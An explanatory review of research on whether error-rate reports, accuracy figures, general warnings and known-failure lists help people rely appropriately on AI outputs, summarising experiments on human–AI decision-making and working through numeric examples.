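# Do published lists of errors help people rely on AI outputs?

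## What an error list is and what it would mean for one to help

An error list is a published account of where a source or system goes wrong. Newspapers print corrections, health authorities publish death rates, aircraft makers send bulletins to pilots, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies release documents, often called system cards, that describe the limits of their models. The publishers mostly hope that people will rely on the source where it is right and check it where it is wrong.

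Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, in which 70 per cent said that generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images on request, errs at least sometimes. Many of them had no idea where it errs. Two respondents raised questions that call for different kinds of error list. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?", and the other wanted to know how often AI is wrong.

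An **error-rate report** gives a figure for how often a system, person or institution is wrong. A weather service issues one when it publishes the share of its next-day rain forecasts that were wrong. A **corrections log** is a record of individual errors of its own that a source has corrected, like the corrections column of a newspaper. A **known-failure list** describes the kinds of input or situation in which a system tends to fail. For example, the manual of a kitchen scale might say that readings below five grams are unreliable.

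A **general warning** is a notice that errors are possible, with no indication of where. A common example is the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" near the box where the user types. Many AI users see a warning like this instead of an error list.

The kinds of error list overlap. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives sample entries for a known-failure list: a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time, and a captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing. The spam-filter entry includes an error rate, but the rate is for one type of email, so users know to check marketing emails flagged as spam. A corrections log is harder to use this way because readers have to work out what the errors have in common before the log can help them with the next one.

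Cabrera and colleagues argue for publishing a model's failures because developers often can't fix them, at least not soon. A modern AI model learns its behaviour from data, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it does. In interviews with other researchers, practitioners described fixing one problem and then seeing the model start to fail somewhere unrelated. The training data needed to fix a particular weakness may also be expensive or hard to get. A description of the failure lets people work with the flawed system in the meantime.

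### Trust and reliance

To judge whether an error list helps, we should measure people's reliance on AI outputs rather than their trust in them. Openness about errors may build trust, as publishers like to say, but Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automatic machinery, write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". People can report their trust in a survey, while reliance means acting on an output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may also think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway.

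How much people say they trust an AI and how much they rely on it are related, but fairly loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a scale of trust and willingness to rely with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of an AI's failures changed how people used it but not how much they said they trusted it, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

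**Appropriate reliance** means following the outputs that are right and rejecting or checking the ones that are wrong. **Overreliance** is following a wrong output, and **underreliance** is rejecting a right one. Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

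Studies apply that definition differently when a person already holds a mistaken belief, asks an AI, and gets the same mistaken answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Ten score only the final decision, which makes this case overreliance even though the AI changed nothing. Ten others also consider what the person thought before seeing the advice, and they exclude the case because there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. Recording the first judgement seems better for testing an error list, since the point is to learn what the list made people do differently.

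*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports such scores for teams of people who answered questions alongside AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped by a correct AI answer. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. That rate rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

Rejecting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one need not do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a community health worker who consults a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. If she acts on a wrong one, she may give a patient the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), however, argues that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance and that researchers have neglected it. Which view is right depends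 mostly on what the person can fall back on. The health worker has a decent alternative to the chatbot, but someone with no supervisor to ask may be worse off for ignoring good advice, and an error list that scares such a person away from the AI altogether does not help them.

### Caution, or telling right from wrong

A list can therefore make people more cautious about every output, or it can help them tell wrong outputs from right ones, and only the second is appropriate reliance.

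Suppose an AI gives a user 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. The user has time to check 20 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. A general warning gives the user no reason to check one answer rather than another, so the user picks 20 at random, catches about 4 errors and misses about 16.

The same user might instead have a known-failure list with one type of question on it. Twenty of the 100 answers are of that type, and 12 of those are wrong. By using the same 20 checks on those answers, the user catches 12 errors and misses the other eight, which are scattered among the 80 answers of other types. Catching 12 errors by checking at random would have taken 60 checks.

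Whether the list helps depends on how the errors cluster. If the listed type had contained only 4 errors in its 20 answers, the list would have been accurate but useless, because that is the same 20% error rate as for all the answers together. Two figures describe the clustering. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall under a description, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers under that description divided by the number of right ones. The listed type has an error ratio of 12 to 8. Its error rate, the more common measure, is 12 in 20, or 60%. The list also helps users judge the answers it leaves out, which have an error rate of 8 in 80, or 10%, where users previously had to assume 20%. It is reasonable to rely on those answers somewhat more, but it would be a mistake to assume they are all correct.

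A random checker is a slightly unfair baseline, because real people look harder at answers that seem odd. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who described their checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works better than checking at random as long as wrong answers look wrong, but it fails on errors that read as smoothly as the truth, a danger Kelley and colleagues also point out.

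A user who checked all 100 answers would catch all 20 errors, but checking takes time, often the time that the AI was supposed to save. One respondent in the same survey explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Some users will discard answers without checking them. A user who discards 20 answers at random loses 16 good ones and 4 bad ones, while a user who discards the 20 listed answers loses 8 good ones and 12 bad ones. Both follow the other 80 answers, so measuring only how much they rely on the AI would show no difference between them.

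Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this difference into a measurement. They consider the cases where a person and an AI disagree, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI. Three scores then matter:

- *B* is the score that the person actually achieves.
- *R* is the best score that a perfectly rational chooser could expect by picking, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's.
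- *Rm* is the best score for a rational chooser who has to follow the AI exactly as often as this person does, but may pick the cases.

The gap *R − Rm* is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap *Rm − B* is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that a rational chooser could gain over always following the better of the two advisers, so that experiments with different payoffs are comparable. If we apply these measures loosely to the users who throw answers away, the reliance loss is zero for both, because each follows 80 answers and 80 deserved following. Their entire loss is discrimination loss, and the list halves the number of wrong answers they follow, from 16 to 8.

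This matters outside toy examples. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but in the reanalysis this lowered their performance very little. The large loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. That loss may be somewhat overstated, because the main calculation compares participants with a rational chooser who could know the right choice in every case. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a more conservative estimate.

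In a more recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). When an AI is usually right, this kind of score can rise simply because people follow more of its advice, right or wrong. The user in the example who accepts all 100 answers handles 80 of them appropriately without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A fair test of an error list therefore has to measure separately how people treat right outputs and wrong ones.

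Two terms from Lee and See help predict which lists could pass such a test. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and it has functional specificity when it differs from one function of the machine to another. An error-rate report for a whole system can help with calibration, but by itself it gives a user no reason to treat one answer differently from the next. Known-failure lists are meant to make trust more specific, so they are more promising in theory.

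### From discovery to action

The figure of 12 errors in the example holds only if the user knows the list and applies it every time. First, somebody has to find the failure and publish it. The user then has to read the entry, remember it, recognise that it applies to the case at hand, and act on it.

A chain of steps like this fails more often than any one of its steps. Suppose the user manages each of the last four steps three times in four, independently of the others. She then completes all four about 32% of the time, and the number of errors she can expect to catch falls from 12 to just under 4, which is no better than the random checks that followed a general warning. These numbers are invented to illustrate how an accurate list can fail to help.

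Cabrera and colleagues' advice on writing entries is mostly about keeping these steps intact. Entries should be simple, so that people remember them. They should be few and limited to common or serious failures, because people who see alerts all the time begin to ignore them. They should also be actionable, helping the user decide whether to override the AI and what to put in place of its answer. In Cabrera and colleagues' own experiment, each description appeared on screen beside the cases it applied to, so participants didn't have to remember it or work out when it was relevant, whereas the reader of a long document about a model has to do both.

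Acting on an entry also takes more than one step. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on plausible but false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on the result. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured how much people relied on the answer in the end, and few measured doubt or checking, so when a warning has no effect, it is hard to tell at which step it failed. Some of the Americans whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed had trouble with the checking step. One wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

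There is also evidence that people may not act on a warning even when they have just seen it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment with 669 writers who could edit a paragraph that an AI had written for them. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up with a specific warning, for instance that AI tends to make a writer's political opinion seem more extreme. They saw the pop-up before they edited and again before they chose between the AI's paragraph and their own. Without any warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. No version of the warning reliably changed either figure. Some writers may have clicked the pop-up away without reading it, and others may have read it and not minded. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because they had seen the warning only seconds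 earlier.

Error lists in AI, journalism, medicine and aviation fail at different steps in this chain. Some never reach the people who need them. Others reach readers who know the relevant entry but don't recognize that it describes the case in front of them.

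## Giving users an accuracy figure or a general warning

An accuracy figure gives the same information as an error rate, since a model that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. It is easy to remember and applies to every output, so users don't have to work out whether it is relevant to a particular case. A general warning takes even less effort to use. Experiments show that both can change how often people follow an AI, but there is much less evidence that either helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

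### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether people pay any attention to an accuracy figure. They recruited participants in the United States online and showed them profiles of real people who had been on a speed date. Each profile gave the person's age and field of study, what they looked for in a partner, and how they had rated the date on qualities such as attractiveness and intelligence. Participants guessed whether the person wanted to see the date again. They then saw the prediction of a machine learning model, a program that learns from past data, and could change their guess. Each participant did this 40 times.

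The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some received no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the speed daters in an earlier test, and were reminded of this figure, the model's *stated accuracy*, with every prediction. The figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies. All four models made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so any difference in how these groups used the predictions came from the stated accuracy.

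After 20 dates, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. This is the model's *observed accuracy*.

Yin and colleagues used two measures of how often people followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the participant's final answer matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer. The switch fraction is the better measure of reliance because it accounts for the participant's first judgement.

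Before they saw any scores, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. People told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching at this stage and 1.4% after the feedback screen. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

People who had read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more, on average, after feedback showed that it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to people comparing the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model's score on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone learned that the model was better than they were. Participants who had beaten the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy, for instance by scoring 70% when the stated accuracy was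 60%, also tended to follow it more after the feedback. If they had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have followed it less.

Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed. In one, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The stated figure still affected their behaviour after they saw the model score 100%, but it had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%. In the other, 1,042 people read figures that were further apart (50% or 90%), and the stated figure affected their behaviour even after the model scored only 55%. Observed accuracy changed people's behaviour whichever figure they had read.

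It makes sense for people to give some weight to the accuracy they observe, since a model may do worse in use than it did in testing. If a model is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer out of 20 is about 6 in 100,000. Participants who read "90%" and then saw 55% therefore had good reason to think the stated figure didn't apply to these dates. But the same model has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against a stated 90%. Yin and colleagues warn that people may distrust an accurate model because its first few predictions happened to go badly. A published figure from a large test can correct for such bad luck, if people still take it into account.

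Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction separates right predictions from wrong ones. The experiments therefore show that a high accuracy figure makes people follow a model more, but not whether they can tell when to follow it. Following the model more probably helped here, because almost everyone was worse at the task than the model. It would have done harm if the model had been worse than its users.

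### Accuracy beside confidence

Many models also produce a confidence score for each prediction, which estimates the chance that it is right. In principle, this gives users the information about individual predictions that an average accuracy figure lacks. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the speed-dating task and showed them both the model's accuracy and its confidence scores. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy after 20 dates was 55% or 95%. The confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1.

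People who saw high confidence scores thought the predictions more likely to be right, by 7.2 percentage points in one comparison, but they didn't reliably follow them more often. In the same comparison, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the fraction of cases in which people switched to the model's prediction by 5.5 points. Once participants had seen how the model scored, that score affected switching more than stated accuracy or confidence did. People who had seen it score 95% switched more often than people who had seen it score 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference was 0.19 for stated accuracy, and confidence had no measurable effect.

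Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They may be right, but the experiment was not a good test of whether confidence scores help people decide which predictions to trust. Each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment compared a generally confident model with a generally unconfident one. For three of the four models, the scores were also only weakly correlated with whether the prediction was right (0.18 to 0.28), so a user who ignored them lost little.

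Studies of confidence information for individual answers are more encouraging. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted a model more on the predictions where its confidence was higher. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) adjusted the wording of language models' explanations so that it sounded only as sure as the model's internal confidence warranted. According to Blanchard and colleagues, who reviewed the work, people then got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Accurate information about a single answer seems able to help people judge that answer in a way that a figure for the whole system can't.

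### Explaining the percentage

Accuracy figures may have modest effects because people don't fully understand them. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, started from a puzzle in the speed-dating results. By their estimate, participants without a figure agreed with the model about 75% of the time, and a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised this only to about 80%. If "95%" meant little to people, a familiar comparison might make the figure clearer.

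In one study, 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications, using twelve facts about each one, such as the applicant's income and credit history. Participants decided, saw an AI system's advice, and decided again. One group saw only the advice. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or French train timetables.

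Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies measurably changed how much people relied on the system, and appropriate reliance didn't improve. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the accuracy figure and 48% with an analogy. The system was right 70% of the time, so participants would have done much better by always following its advice. Their skill with numbers made no detectable difference either, which counts against the idea that they struggled to understand the percentage.

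Some participants had trouble with the analogies. "I don't know the punctuality of French trains," one wrote. Another usually distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system too. People who knew the subject of their analogy found it more useful and felt they understood the system better, but their decisions didn't reflect this. Of the 57 people who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 said the percentage had been clear enough without one.

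In a second study, He and colleagues gave each of 248 people analogies from three subjects, so that one person's dislike of trains or vaccines couldn't explain the result. The analogies again did not lead people to rely on the AI appropriately.

He and colleagues suggest that people probably overrate their own ability, but leave this for others to investigate. Someone who believes she judges loans correctly 85% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, even if she understands that figure perfectly. In a pilot study, 20 people judged the loan cases without advice and got 43% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing, although the researchers had deliberately included some hard cases. Overconfidence is also consistent with the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own score next to the model's. Participants in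 the loan study got no such feedback. If overconfidence is the cause, reporting an AI's error rate would work better if users also saw their own.

The 75% figure may also have been too close to the middle to have a detectable effect. In the speed-dating experiment, stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had none compared with giving no figure. He and colleagues also chose the size of their first study to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. Their results are good evidence that explaining a middling accuracy figure does little, but they don't rule out an effect of very high or very low figures.

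### General warnings

The three studies described so far used small models built to make one kind of prediction. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested warnings on advice from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released that year. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test (the LSAT) and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of glass jars. Participants answered, read the advice, and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

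Bo and colleagues showed one group the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer, which told them to verify the information because the model might not know their full situation. For a third group, the words the model had been least certain about were highlighted in red and pink. A fourth group got an argument for an answer, or the steps of a calculation, without the answer, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

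On the logic questions, participants whose first answer differed from the advice followed it at these rates:

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often, and with plain advice the ratio was close to 1. Highlighting and implicit answers both reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow less of the correct advice, but that drop was small enough to be chance. The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio.

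None of the interventions improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. The implicit answers again made people resist more of the bad advice, but by the most sensitive measure they also cut the share of good advice people used from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions can reduce overreliance but generally fail to improve appropriate reliance.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is odd, because the same sentence on every answer can't show users which answers are wrong. The best explanation is probably that it prompted people to think again, which can work with a logic puzzle because everything needed to check the answer is on the screen. But nobody can verify a count of jellybeans from a photograph in which half of them are hidden. If that is right, a general warning could help with answers that users can check themselves and would do little for the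 rest.

The result may also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with plain advice twelve times, for three interventions on one logic measure and three measures of the jar task. At their threshold, about one comparison in twenty would look significant by chance, and the disclaimer's result only just met that threshold. The groups didn't differ significantly in the accuracy of their final answers on the logic questions.

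Whether a warning helps also depends on how much of the advice is wrong. A warning that makes people more cautious looks good in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, but the same increase in caution does more harm as models improve. Suppose an intervention has the effect that highlighting appeared to have, so that people follow 52% of correct advice instead of 66%, and 38% of wrong advice instead of 56%. In 100 disagreements with an AI that is wrong half the time, they would follow about 9 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. If the AI is wrong in only 10 of those disagreements, they would follow about 2 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right ones.

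Other evidence on general warnings is mixed and mostly discouraging. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model. But in a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its advice when making diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues (2025) made people more sceptical of AI as a source in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues, who describe both experiments, conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. They see more promise in descriptions of where a system tends to fail.

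Permanent warnings may also become less effective over time. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered four questions, while a regular user might see the same warning under thousands of answers. Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore it, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. Companies that post these warnings often also advertise their products as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the advertising can undo any scepticism the warning creates.

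### What one average is good for

Suppose a user knows only that an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. That gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so her best policy is to accept every answer if she would do worse than 80% on her own, and to ignore the AI if she would do better.

A user can expect more right answers from an 80% accurate AI by accepting everything than by accepting a random 80% of its answers. If she accepts 80 answers out of 100 at random and reverses the other 20, she can expect 64 of the accepted answers to be right, plus 4 of the reversed ones, for a total of 68. Accepting all 100 would give her 80. Following the AI at a rate that matches its stated accuracy looks well calibrated, but it only helps if the answers she rejects are mostly wrong.

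An average accuracy figure can help a user decide when to defer to the AI if she also knows how sure to be of her own answers. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and disagrees with her on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, she should switch to the AI's answer only if she is less than 80% sure of her own.

This depends on people judging their own confidence well, and the experiments suggest that they often don't. Overconfidence explains why people neglected good advice on loans, according to He and colleagues. In Bo and colleagues' logic task, participants gained more confidence, on average, after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after rightly doing so. An overall accuracy figure also misleads users whenever the AI's accuracy varies from one kind of question to another. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about geography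 and 40% of the time about tax. A user who applies the 80% figure to both will defer too little on geography and far too much on tax.

Averages are more useful for choosing between systems. If one system is right 90% of the time on a user's kind of question and another 70%, a user who accepts every answer will accept 20 fewer wrong ones in every 100 with the first. She makes this choice only once, and she doesn't need to know which answers are wrong to make it. Patients could in principle use surgeons' published death rates in the same way.

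People seem willing to use accuracy figures to judge models. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), who showed people pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime and asked which they preferred. Stated accuracy was among the features that most influenced their choices, along with who had made the model and how much data it had learned from. Participants paid less attention to whether that data was relevant to the task. That is worrying because, as Rechkemmer and Yin note, the same model can truthfully have two different stated accuracies if its developers test it on two different sets of data. Accuracy figures are comparable only if they come from the same test, and they help users only if that test resembles what they want to do.

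A single accuracy figure also combines errors that users may not regard as equally bad. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), who asked people what performance they would accept in applications such as monitoring electricity use. Respondents generally minded missed detections more than false alarms, but how much more depended on the application. Two systems with the same overall accuracy could differ a good deal in how many of their errors are missed detections.

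A chatbot's score when tested alone may also fail to predict how well people do with its help. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios, and some of them had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever resources they normally would. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap to the interaction between people and models, and not just to the models' own errors. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier to consult. Still, telling those users that the models had an error rate of about 5% would have badly misled them about their own chances of being right.

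## Telling users which kinds of question an AI gets wrong

Lists of an AI's known failures are more specific than accuracy figures. Some researchers have tested them by showing each entry beside the cases it applies to, and others by teaching people the entries beforehand and leaving them to recognise the cases. Showing entries beside cases seems to help somewhat, mostly when people can correct the AI. Teaching them beforehand has helped people predict an AI's failures, but it is less clear that it leads to better decisions.

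### Entries displayed beside each case

Cabrera and colleagues call their entries behaviour descriptions, which are details of how an AI performs on a particular subgroup of cases. They recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person one of three tasks. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed there, some sorted satellite photographs into ten kinds of scene, and the rest identified birds from ten species. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers plus a description whenever one applied.

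Cabrera and colleagues made up the AI's answers instead of using a real AI, so that they could control where it failed. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five cases from one group it was weak on, and one of the five from another. Participants who saw its answers had read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases.

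In the review task, the AI was weak on reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the satellite task, it mixed up clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. In the bird task, it confused two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. The descriptions were short, resembling "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" for reviews and "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time" for images.

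On reviews, people with the AI and the descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher than people working alone (95% confidence interval 6 to 22). On birds, the difference was about 8 points (0 to 16), and person and AI together did better than either alone. On satellite images, there was no measurable difference, because people were already right about 90% of the time without help.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of the descriptions because they measure the effect of the AI and the descriptions together. Comparing people who had both with people who had only the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and those two groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

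The results for the separate groups of cases are more informative. Cabrera and colleagues argue that descriptions improve results in two ways. The one they had expected, helping people spot the AI's failures, appeared with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart fairly well on their own, but they did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. Adding the descriptions reversed this drop. Error lists are meant to do this, but it happened in only one of the six weak groups. In the satellite task, people noticed the AI's mistakes without any prompting.

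In the review task, the descriptions made no measurable difference to the cases they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so always picking the opposite of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. A participant who reversed every flagged answer and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants could have worked out this strategy from the percentage they were given, but they didn't. Descriptions that told users what to do might have helped more.

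In the second route, which surprised the researchers, people who saw descriptions of the weak groups seemed to follow the AI more on ordinary cases, where it was 95% accurate. Cabrera and colleagues think an AI seems more reliable elsewhere when its errors are confined to predictable groups. They call this the more consistent of the two effects, but the evidence for it is thin. On ordinary reviews, people with descriptions scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, and people with the AI but no descriptions scored about 13 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups with an AI, on reviews or on birds. If the effect is real, it helps users only when the list is nearly complete, as it was here.

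Descriptions may also take time to work. On reviews, people with and without them started at about the same level, and those with descriptions then improved by roughly 0.6 percentage points per case. On birds, people with descriptions improved by about 0.3 points per case. Cabrera and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with a real model. They asked 272 people to judge whether particular Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and type of job. Most participants had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree, a simple model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the main model would err. The tree also sorted the Californians into groups.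 One set of participants saw the main model's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to each prediction, while others saw its confidence, its overall accuracy, or just the prediction.

People with no AI were right 78.0% of the time. Those shown a bare prediction scored 79.0%, and those also shown the overall accuracy figure scored 79.6%. People who saw the accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%, and those who saw the model's confidence scored 82.5%. Both of the last two scores were significantly higher than the score without AI. Showing the accuracy for similar individuals improved on a bare prediction by only 2.5 points, or about 1.4 standard errors by a rough calculation, so the gain could be chance.

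Behzad and colleagues also chose the cases so that half of the AI's wrong predictions came with a reassuringly high figure. Participants who saw the figures followed the AI more on those errors than people who saw only predictions, and less on the errors where the figure was low. So people act on information about a type of case even when it is misleading. Misleading figures would be common in practice, since the decision tree correctly predicted whether the main model would err only 66% of the time.

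### Teaching the entries in advance

In both of those experiments, the software selected the entry that applied. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn the entries first and apply them unaided. Onboarding is a training session before people start working with a system. To automate it, Mozannar and colleagues built IntegrAI, an algorithm that identifies what people need to learn about an AI and puts it into words.

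The algorithm starts from records of how people already use the AI, since there is no point in teaching them to ignore answers that they ignore anyway. It converts each image or question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar items get similar numbers. Items then behave like points in space, and the algorithm can search for a region of neighbouring points where one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes. For a region *N*, the benefit of the advice is

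*gain(N)* = sum over all cases in *N* of (*loss under current habits* − *loss when following the advice*)

where the loss is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. A region can't be too small or too large, and enough of its cases have to call for the same advice. Once the algorithm has found a region, it looks for another that would improve on the advice so far.

A language model then describes each region by summarising what distinguishes 15 examples inside it from five outside it. The algorithm finds an outside example that fits the summary well and an inside example that fits it badly, then has the model revise the summary to account for both. In one illustration, the first summary described highways at night. After two more rounds, it also mentioned that the highways were uncongested, which distinguished them from busy city streets.

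Each lesson in the onboarding covers one region. The participant judges an example, with the AI's answer available, and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and the AI in that region, and a gallery of other examples. At the end she repeats the lessons where she made a mistake.

Onboarding improved accuracy when people used an AI to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People alone were right 78.5% of the time, and the AI alone 79.0%. People who used the AI scored 77.2% without onboarding and 82.6% after it. The gain of 5.4 points was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042).

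It isn't clear that the descriptions produced this gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different algorithm's regions, but saw no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, and the remaining gap of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. Many of the descriptions were also vague. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Participants may have learned more from the examples and feedback than from the descriptions.

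The second task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Participants saw answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, with a one-sentence explanation of each. Mozannar and colleagues picked 14 subjects, including five where the model was unusually strong and five where it was unusually weak, so a failure list had plenty to describe. People alone got 52.8% of the questions right and the model alone got 72.9%. People working with the model scored 75.0% without onboarding and 74.4% with it.

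Showing the advice and description on the screen, without onboarding, didn't help either. Those participants scored lower, at 69.8%, although after correction the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10). They also took about six seconds longer per question.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement: the model was much better at the questions than the participants, and its explanations were convincing. The gap in ability matters a great deal. Suppose the model is right on 45% of the questions in its worst subject, and a participant would get 40% right by herself. An entry that warns her about this subject is accurate, but she should still follow the model. In the traffic-light task, people and the AI were about equally good overall, so people were more likely to be able to correct the AI's weaknesses.

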